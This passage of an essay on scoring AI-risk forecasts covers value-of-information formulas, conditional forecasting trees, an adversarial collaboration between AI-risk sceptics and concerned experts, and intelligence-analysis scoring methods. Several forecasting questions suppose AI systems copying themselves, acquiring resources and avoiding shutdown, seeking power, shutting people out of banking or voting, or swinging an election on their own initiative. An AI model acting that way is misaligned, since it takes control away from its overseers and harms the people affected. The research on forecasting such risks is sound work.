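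VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

where D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the answer leaves the forecast unchanged. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the same calculation as a short program, using base-10 logarithms. The result is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on U to improve from learning the answer to c.

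People who are nearly certain about U have little left to learn, so their raw values are always small. To compare them with others, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the largest value possible, which would come from learning the answer to U itself:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

Percentage of maximum = 100 × VOI / maximum VOI

This percentage can be read as the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the question's answer to remove. The table applies it to the examples above and to a rare but dramatic event, with the scenario as U.

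| Chance of event if scenario is right | Chance if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 2.3% | 46% |
| 2% | 0.05% | 40 | 82% | 9.8% | 1.1% |

The rare event has the highest likelihood ratio but the lowest value of information. It would be major news, but a grader who built a scorecard from such events would probably record only "no" answers for years, without changing anyone's mind.

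### How conditional trees find questions

McCaslin and colleagues began by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about what would change their minds. The interviews took place between May 2022 and October 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Each began with the interviewee's probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100.

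The interviewee then thought of events that could happen by about 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would greatly raise their estimated probability of extinction. They picked the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. Then they imagined that it had happened and repeated the exercise for a later date, usually 2050, and again for 2070. This produces a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and each path ends in a revised probability of extinction. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

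A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, a few of which it never finished writing. The team tried to keep each idea's meaning, but it moved thresholds and dropped conditions when an answer looked too predictable. One expert had worried that small groups could make a virus capable of causing extinction. The finished question was whether, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of experts will think such a pathogen is or will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% will think it could then cost less than $5 million. This is much easier to resolve than the original idea, but it measures experts' expectations rather than what small groups can do.

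Eight superforecasters then screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. The survivors went into a longer survey with a suggested 20 minutes per question. For each one, forecasters gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of extinction after a "yes". The probability after a "no" follows from those numbers and their overall estimate:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

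The survey software checked that the implied probability of extinction without the event was not negative. At first it often was, because people gave the event and extinction together a higher probability than extinction alone. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in Istanbul.

Superforecasters rated 13 questions from the trees and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = .10).

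Several things make the factor of nine less impressive than it sounds. The eight people who rated the questions had also screened the tree questions, partly for high value of information. The popular questions had only needed to attract many users, who may just have enjoyed forecasting them. One person's answer also had a large effect. The top question for 2030 was about "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut many people out of things like bank accounts or voting, and it averaged 3.6% of the maximum value of information. One superforecaster gave it a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a response worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Without that one answer, the advantage of the tree questions would fall from nine times to about six.

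McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, though only four to six of them answered any given question. The superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average, and these experts put it at 16.8%. They disagreed about which questions mattered, too:

| Question | Superforecasters: percentage of maximum | Concerned experts: percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
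| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (a popular question) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

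With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. But the experts did rate the questions for 2050 to 2070 as more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum against 0.6% (p = .043). The people who take the risk most seriously therefore expect to learn less from questions that can be scored soon than from those whose answers are decades away.

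Guessing what other people would find informative was also hard. When McCaslin and colleagues screened the questions, five of their coworkers stood in for the concerned experts. As a check, the researchers included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the rankings, and the real experts rated it second among the questions for 2030.

To build a full tree, seven superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would fall to 0.3 times its current level if none of the four events happened, and rise to 10.7 times that level if all four did. The current level was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey, mostly because one forecaster had moved from 1% to 4.2%.

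The ratings measure what people expect to learn, and nobody yet knows whether they will learn it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again when the 2030 questions resolve. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series, the public can forecast the chance of extinction, the answers to four of the most informative questions, and the chance of extinction given each answer.

The process is also laborious, with more than 20 interviews and weeks of question writing. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a possible shortcut that its author and Rajashree Agrawal tried at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the room wrote questions that might help forecast a harder one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half forecast those questions and others written by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which.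 The model's questions came out as more informative on average. The test was very small, but GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than current models.

### What would make the two sides agree?

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and asks them to agree on what evidence would settle the question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

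The concerned and sceptical groups hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, that governments and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

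Participants proposed near-term questions that might matter to the larger one, and made forecasts on the best of them. Some of the most informative are below. (Every figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people.)

| Group | What happens by 2030 | Chance | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
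| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Concerned | METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Sceptics | METR or a similar group makes the finding above | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
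| Sceptics | Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.5% |

METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Other questions near the top of the sceptics' list were whether AI would swing an election on its own initiative and whether developers would shut down an expensive system because it sought power.

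Each group expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. This makes sense, since experts one trusts would presumably change their minds for good reasons, but it is a poor test of a scenario because it leaves those reasons unspecified. Trust between the groups was also uneven, as the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds, while the median concerned participant expected to learn a little from superforecasters doing so.

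Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and another was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Both questions cover common topics in debates about AI and are easy to resolve. In an example from the project's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a participant called Eve, who gave a 15% chance to a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The question had no value to her because her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3% whatever the answer.

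### How much of the gap did the questions explain?

The METR question did most to bring the sides together, and it would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
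| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap between Blake and Yael is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.) If METR did make the finding, Blake and Yael would disagree more. They can expect to agree more only because METR probably won't make it, in which case Yael will worry less.

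The small effect follows partly from arithmetic. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance they will ever raise that to 1%, because the average of their possible future beliefs has to equal their present one.

The groups also agreed about much of what AI will be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Because both groups expect progress towards that point, seeing it happen would do little to show which group is right. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their median chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group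 and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their dispute about 2100 is therefore about how quickly change will come and whether society will respond in time. Questions about 2030 can only begin to test this.

Better questions may exist, and the answers to several together could matter more than the answer to any one, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations. Some questions also mattered more to individuals than the group medians suggest. For at least half of each group, some question was worth 5% or more of the maximum.

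A more serious doubt is whether people know how they would react. The researchers asked twice, in slightly different wording, about a pair of AI disasters with a rising death toll. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of catastrophe after a "yes" was 37%, well above their estimate after a "no". When they spent about an hour, the estimate after a "yes" was 17%, below their estimate after a "no", so even the direction of the update had changed with more thought. Similarly, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

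The lack of agreement is not unusual for this kind of project. Beliefs did not change much in this one, which was published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025). *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars in adversarial collaborations reported that anyone had changed their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and about 41% gave a complicated answer.

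### Have any of the questions resolved?

Most of the collaboration's questions stay open until 2030, but one already seems to be settled. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and its proof with AI in November 2026 appears to meet the condition. Formally, a panel still has to rule that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

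The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, for Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.64, so the sceptics were less wrong about one of the most impressive things AI has done. But the 2023 answers imply that the result should hardly change anyone's view of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was "yes" and about 24% if it was "no", while the sceptics' median estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%. The question's value was 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic.

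Somebody could therefore test the whole method before 2030, with little effort, by asking the 22 participants for their current estimates and how much the proof contributed to any change. If many say it changed their estimates a lot, their other conditional forecasts deserve less trust.

The METR question can resolve "yes" at any time but cannot resolve "no" before the end of 2030. The typical pair would move closer together after a "no", so most of the agreement the researchers expect from the question cannot come before then.

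### Comparing rival stories

Intelligence analysts have long had a method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, that serves the same purpose as the likelihood ratio without requiring numbers. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts choose the most plausible explanation early and then collect evidence that fits it, without noticing that the evidence fits other explanations equally well. He compared such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

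The analyst first lists all reasonable hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who hold different views, and then lists the evidence, including the absence of things they would expect to see. They make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then go row by row, checking whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. They remove evidence that fits every hypothesis, because it doesn't help distinguish between them. They then try to reject hypotheses, and favour the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful pieces of evidence, report how likely the alternatives are, and name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

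A simplified table for AI might look like this:

| Observation | Fast takeoff | Gradual disempowerment | AI as an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies invest more in AI each year | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| AI proves a famous conjecture | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| AI speeds up a leading company's research tenfold within a year | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
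| Taxes on work shrink for 20 years with no sudden jump in AI ability | Inconsistent | Consistent | Neutral |

Heuer's method would remove the rows on investment and the conjecture, although a supporter of any of these stories might mention them first. Listing rival stories by name also guards against the mistake in the earlier example, where a reader forgot that AI progress might be fast but safe.

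But the table loses information. An event with an 80% chance under one hypothesis and 60% under another is marked "consistent" with both. Yet if ten independent events of that kind all happened, they would favor the first hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of about 18. Counting inconsistencies also ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with, and counts the same evidence twice if it appears in two rows.

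Experiments give little reason to think the method makes analysts more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues asked people to investigate an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour an initial explanation, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same intake who had not. The task had a correct answer that could be calculated with Bayes' rule, and the untrained group came slightly closer to it. In a related 2019 paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined analysts' written work and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less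 consistent.

The trained analysts in the 2018 experiment did better only at judging how useful each piece of information was. Choosing questions requires that skill, so a table of rival hypotheses may still be worth drawing up for a scenario, as long as nobody uses the count of inconsistencies to decide which hypothesis is right. For that decision, Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple statistics. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

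## How can prose forecasts be scored when they give no numbers?

Averaging analysts' probabilities works only if they state them, and most intelligence reports use phrases like "likely" or "a fair chance" instead. Many AI scenarios don't include even these phrases. A grader has to infer how confident the author was, then decide whether a loosely described event happened. American intelligence agencies first tried to do this in the 1950s.

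### The CIA's validity studies

Between 1955 and 1962, US intelligence agencies reviewed more than 200 National Intelligence Estimates, the reports that give senior officials the agencies' joint view of a subject. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, led the work with his deputy, Abbot Smith. When the agencies revised an estimate, each submitted a critique of the old one, and Kent's office combined the critiques into a "validity study", usually with a page or two of findings. The office produced about 150 of these studies.

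The reviewers gave roughly three kinds of verdict on a judgement: valid, flawed, or too early to tell. They published no counts or percentages, and historians have found no common criteria behind the verdicts. Most studies concluded that the main judgements were "generally accurate" or "substantially correct". These conclusions are weak evidence of accuracy because the agencies were grading their own work with the original text in front of them.

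Some verdicts were lenient, such as the one on an estimate of Soviet science. It had missed several specific developments, but the reviewers thought this "in no way affected the validity of the main estimates". Other verdicts were too harsh. A 1956 estimate gave "a somewhat better than even chance" of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months, and the reviewers called it incorrect because no settlement came. If the phrase meant 55%, a single outcome can't show that the number was wrong. The forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.20 if the settlement had come.

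In 1958, Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found most of their hundreds of judgements sound. He also found three serious errors, in which the agencies had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. These were largely errors of omission, which a grader will miss by scoring only the forecasts that were written down.

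The programme petered out in 1962. Kent later wrote that his office was "dismayed" at its failure to do a more convincing job and "much relieved" when the work stopped. In 1969, Smith explained why he thought a full statistical count was not worth attempting:

- There were too many judgements. As Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, quote him, a grader would have to scan "not less than 25,000" for a period of nearly 20 years.
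- Many judgements were conditional, hedged with "probably", or tucked away in subordinate clauses.
- Many were too easy. Smith compared the resulting average to that of a major-league baseball team playing "a scrub outfit in a sandlot".
- The tone of a whole document affects its readers as well as the individual statements.
- Estimates can change what happens. A 1961 study of estimates on India noted that some forecasts may have failed because American policy changed after an estimate, or even because of it.

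In the 1970s, someone in the intelligence community kept a running score of political estimates for a year. Half of the events never resolved. Many of the others happened, "but not quite in the way described", or were almost certain to happen from the start. A later report called the exercise futile.

### What does "likely" mean?

Vague wording can also mislead the people who use a forecast. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their report, put the chance of success at about 30%, but the version that went to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Gray expected people to understand this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

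Kent wanted analysts to tie such phrases to ranges of numbers, and he called the colleagues who resisted "poets". US agencies later adopted a scale of seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that "likely" covers about 58% to 72% if the terms divide the range of probabilities evenly. They also cite 20 studies in which people took the word to mean about 69% on average.

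Interpretations vary widely around that average. In one experiment, people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. If the event happens, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 at 30% and 0.04 at 80%. An author who can choose the number afterwards can pick whichever scores better, so a fair grader has to fix it without knowing the outcome, or at least without letting the author choose it.

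### The inferred-probability method

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, give the jobs of interpreting the text and judging the outcome to different people. Their method has four steps:

1. Someone follows a written protocol to list every event that the document forecasts without an "if". They stay close to the original wording, however vague it is.
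2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability that it implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The average is the inferred probability.
3. Raters who have seen neither the document nor the inferred probabilities research whether each event happened. They get the statement in the past tense and choose from five answers, from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.
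4. The researchers score the inferred probabilities against the outcomes as if the author had stated them.

The table follows one sentence from a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq through these steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original text | The involvement of outside actors is "not likely to be a major driver of violence" |
| Event | From January 2007 to July 2009, outsiders' involvement will not be a major driver of Iraq's violence |
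| Readers | 80%, 85%, and one who gave no answer |
| Inferred probability | 83% |
| Raters | One said the statement was false, and one didn't know |
| Absolute error | 0.83 (a Brier score of 0.69) |

The readers had little trouble with "not likely". In an earlier version of the work, described in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), five people read the same passage and their answers all fell between 70% and 85%. The difficult phrase was "major driver", and the estimate gets a terrible score for this sentence because one rater decided what the phrase meant and the other declined to.

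### What 14 documents showed

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine forecasts by Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three by the defence publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. These contained 237 forecast events. Three people with experience in intelligence or policy read all 14 documents, and their inferred probabilities had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The readers also differed systematically, with one's probabilities averaging 71% and another's 62%. A score based on a single reader will therefore reflect that reader's habits as well as the text.

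When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers accepted a verdict from one rater as long as the other did not contradict it. This settled 187 events, of which 115 had happened. It left 50 events (21%) unsettled, a big improvement on the half left unsettled in the 1970s box score.

The mean absolute error, the average distance between the probability and the outcome, was 0.356. Saying 50% every time would have given 0.5. The events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%, which looks poor too. Calibration was much better, with an average gap of 0.11 between the inferred probability and the share of events that happened:

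| Inferred probability, to the nearest 10% | Events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 24 | 25% |
| 40% to 60% | 43 | 40% |
| 70% | 29 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 83% |

Lehner and colleagues trust the calibration result but largely discount the error score, because writers of such documents are selective about which forecasts they include. Writers with limited space leave out the obvious, so few forecasts are near 0% or 100%. They also prefer to describe what probably will happen rather than what probably won't. As a result, 61% of the forecasts were between 70% and 90%. Someone whose forecasts are all near 75% can be perfectly calibrated and still have an average error of about 0.375 and almost no discrimination. Calibration depends only on whether events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time, and Lehner and colleagues could think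 of no reason why the writers' selection would improve it.

Absolute error is also not a proper scoring rule, as they acknowledge. The forecaster whose events each had a 75% chance could cut the error from 0.375 to 0.25 by claiming to be certain of all of them. The Brier score is fairer, and comes to about 0.20 for the 187 events when calculated from the rounded probabilities. Giving every event a 61% chance, which is how often they happened overall, would have scored 0.24. So the documents carried some information about which events would happen, but not much.

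Vague writing can inflate calibration scores. A blind rater has no reason to favour the author but may still find a vague statement easy to agree with. One event on the Iraq list was that Syria would take "less than adequate measures" to stop foreign jihadists, and both raters said it had. It is hard to imagine what Syria could have done to make them say no. An author who uses confident language mostly for statements like that will get a good calibration curve without much foresight.

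The raters also made mistakes. Two independent raters who are each right 88% of the time would agree on about 79% of events, so Lehner and colleagues used 88% to correct their results. The correction raised the estimated share of 90% forecasts that came true from 80% to 84% but hardly changed the overall results. It assumes that the raters' errors were independent, but two people who rely on the same misleading news story will make the same mistake.

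Hindsight may also have affected the scores, because the readers of 11 documents inferred probabilities after the forecast period had ended. They might have read more confidence into forecasts they knew had come true. For three Stratfor forecasts for 2011, the readers worked near the start of that year. Calibration was nearly the same for these, and the gap between the average probability of events that happened and those that did not was wider, at 0.37 compared with 0.15. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because much of the wider gap came from the Sudan forecast, where the readers inferred an average of 7.5% for 14 events that did not happen.

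### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Once prose forecasts have numbers, a grader can compare them with other forecasts of the same events. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports. They posted the questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts bet with points. 71 of the questions were precisely worded, and 28 kept the reports' fuzzy language. Five experienced analysts who took no part in the market inferred probabilities from the reports.

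The market's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. The market had newer information, since the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports appeared. But its lead was smaller for reports more than 50 days old, where newer information should have helped it most. The readers' second set of probabilities, which took current events into account, had an error of 0.394, still well above the market's.

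Neither did well in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so calling every event impossible would have given an average error of about 0.18. The reports' calibration was also far worse than in the 2012 study. Two of the 22 events that the readers put between 40% and 60% happened, as did eight of the 24 they put between 60% and 80%. Stastny and Lehner had no obvious explanation but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

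One possible cause is the precise wording of the questions. A report might warn of "widespread internal violence", while the matching question would require at least 100 deaths within a week. (This example is fictional, because the real reports are secret.) Violence that meets the stricter definition happens less often, so the original warning looks overconfident. Precise wording can't be the only cause, because the error was slightly higher on the fuzzy questions, at 0.427 against 0.412.

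The readers also disagreed far more than in the earlier study. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, they inferred probabilities that differed by 50 percentage points or more. The method's logic implies that a text does not really contain a forecast if one person reads it as 20% and another as 70%.

### Was it the reports or the readers?

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that Stastny and Lehner's study had mostly tested its five readers. The readers had given their own forecasts just before reading each report, and Mandel doubted that anyone could then ignore those numbers. The readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the ones they inferred from the reports.

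| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market before reading the report and perhaps slightly more accurate afterwards. They did worse than the market only when they had to say what the report implied. Individual readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. Mandel also noted that market participants choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts usually have to write about what their managers assign. He concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out an advantage for prediction markets.

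In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that a correlation between readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they inferred from the prose was to be expected. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies out a website's forecasts. The two lists will be strongly correlated because summer is warmer than winter, even if the copying is perfectly accurate. A fairer test compares one reader's inferred probabilities with another reader's own forecasts, since the first reader's personal bias can't cause that correlation. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that bias explains about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

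Lehner and Stastny seem right that bias was modest, but random misreading could by itself explain why the reports scored worse than the market. If readers' numbers scatter around what a report implies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the scatter alone adds about 0.06 to the Brier score, which is the entire gap between the reports and the market. That much scatter is plausible, since readers often differed by 50 points.

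The study measured the reports "as those reports were understood by readers". An author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, so there may be no true probability for readers to recover. Measuring readers' understanding is reasonable because policymakers act on what they understand. But a bad score, whether for these reports or for an AI scenario, may reflect poor writing rather than poor foresight.

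### Analysts who wrote down the numbers

In a Canadian project, analysts recorded probabilities for their own forecasts, so researchers didn't have to infer them from the wording. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 15 analysts who worked on the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From March 2005 to December 2011, they gave each unconditional forecast in their internal drafts one of nine probabilities, ranging from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The finished reports contained only words, such as "almost certain" for one forecast rated 9 out of 10.

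The drafts contained 3,881 judgements. About 60% were unconditional forecasts, 15% were conditional, and 25% explained past or present events. Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. They found a clear outcome for 1,562 forecasts. After some smaller exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514.

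The Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Differences between the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting. The Canadian analysts were, if anything, too cautious, especially on hard or important questions. Replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with certainty, and so on would have reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. However, Mandel and Barnes chose these adjustments using the same forecasts.

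| Forecasts | Who supplied the number | Number scored | Typical calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratfor, Jane's and two US estimates | Readers | 187 | 13 points | About 0.20 |
| 41 US intelligence reports | Readers | 99 | 31 points | 0.25 |
| US prediction market | Traders | 99 | 22 points | 0.19 |
| Canadian intelligence reports | The analysts | 1,514 | 13 points | 0.07 |

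(The typical gap here is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large misses than the simple average of 0.11 reported earlier.)

The table can't show how much of the Canadian advantage comes from knowing the analysts' real probabilities, because the Canadian questions were different and may have been easier. An abstract for the follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, reports that easy topics were not the main explanation, since the analysts did as well on their key judgements as on forecasts in general. Of 3,622 forecasts, the paper scored 2,013 whose verbal probabilities could be translated into numbers.

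Excluding unclear cases could also have made the Canadians look more accurate than they were. Mandel and Barnes checked this by counting ambiguous outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. In a separate check, they counted forecasts worded with "could" or "might" as 50%, which raised it to 0.097. Those assumptions are mild, but the result would hold even under a much harsher one. If the 381 ambiguous forecasts had averaged a poor score of 0.5, the overall score would still have been about 0.16.

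### How much of Smith's case is left?

Friedman and Zeckhauser dispute the claim that intelligence judgements cannot be scored, and they answer several of Smith's objections convincingly. They accept his figure of 25,000 judgements but ask why one person should have to check them all. They say four people could keep up by checking one judgement each a day. Those four would have to work six days a week, but five people could keep up working five days a week. Better still, analysts could log their main forecasts in a database whenever they submit a report.

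They also reject the argument that nobody can call a probabilistic forecast right or wrong, because bad forecasters reveal themselves over many forecasts. It doesn't matter that each event is unique, because the aim is to measure the analysts' judgement rather than the true probability of an event. Analysts could keep using words in their reports and record numbers internally. Even without numbers, a grader could check whether events described as "very likely" happen more often than those described as "likely".

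Easy predictions mainly distort comparisons between forecasters. The best possible forecast of a coin toss has a Brier score of 0.25, while the best possible forecast of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace scores about 0.07 on average, though neither takes any insight. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore compare only analysts who work on similar subjects. The inferred-probability method also partly addresses Smith's point about tone, because readers study the whole document before assigning a probability to any sentence.

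Warnings that change events are harder to score. In 2010, Lehner and colleagues suggested testing whether this influence affects measured accuracy, by sorting forecasts into those that clearly influenced events, those that possibly did and those that clearly did not, then comparing the accuracy of each group. They saw no sign of the effect in their first ten documents, where calibration was reasonable, but a sample that small could easily fail to show it, especially if it applies to only a few important warnings. They also noted that a useful early warning often concerns something improbable. If forecasters give such events "a small chance" and the events usually don't happen, the warnings are well calibrated and should not count as failures.

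Conditional forecasts remain largely unscored. The inferred-probability method leaves them out, and so did the Canadian study, which excluded 15% of its judgements for this reason. A grader of AI scenarios would have to exclude a much larger share, because so many of the claims depend on what governments and companies do. Friedman and Zeckhauser's database would also help with omissions, by showing whether analysts had considered a surprising event at all, but it wouldn't give them a score for overlooking it.

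They thought the inferred-probability method took too much work for broad use in intelligence agencies. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations still don't track how accurate their forecasts are. The work involved can't be the only reason, since logging numbers as the Canadians did takes little effort.

### Applying the method to an AI scenario

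None of these studies used a text about AI. The predictions graded in *Hurtling through 2026* already came with probabilities, so nobody had to infer them from prose. Applying the full method to an AI scenario would require someone to extract the claims, at least five readers, and two or three raters. This is manageable for a scenario with 50 or 100 claims.

The second step may be the most awkward. An intelligence report includes words like "probably", whereas *AI 2027* describes a theft or a breakthrough as if it had happened. A reader who considers only the story might reasonably infer 95% for every event, although the authors were much less sure. Suppose they would have given ten of these events a 40% chance each, and four happen. The Brier score worsens from 0.24 with their number to 0.54 with the reader's. Readers would therefore need to see what the authors said elsewhere about their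 confidence, so that the authors don't get a worse score just for writing a story.

*Gradual Disempowerment* suits the method better because it is an argument with ordinary hedges. It doesn't give dates, but Lehner and colleagues had the same problem with some of their documents and chose a period themselves. A grader could ask readers what the paper implies for 2030, 2035 and 2045. If readers leave most of the answers blank or give widely different ones, the paper doesn't make a forecast for those years, and its supporters shouldn't later claim that it did.

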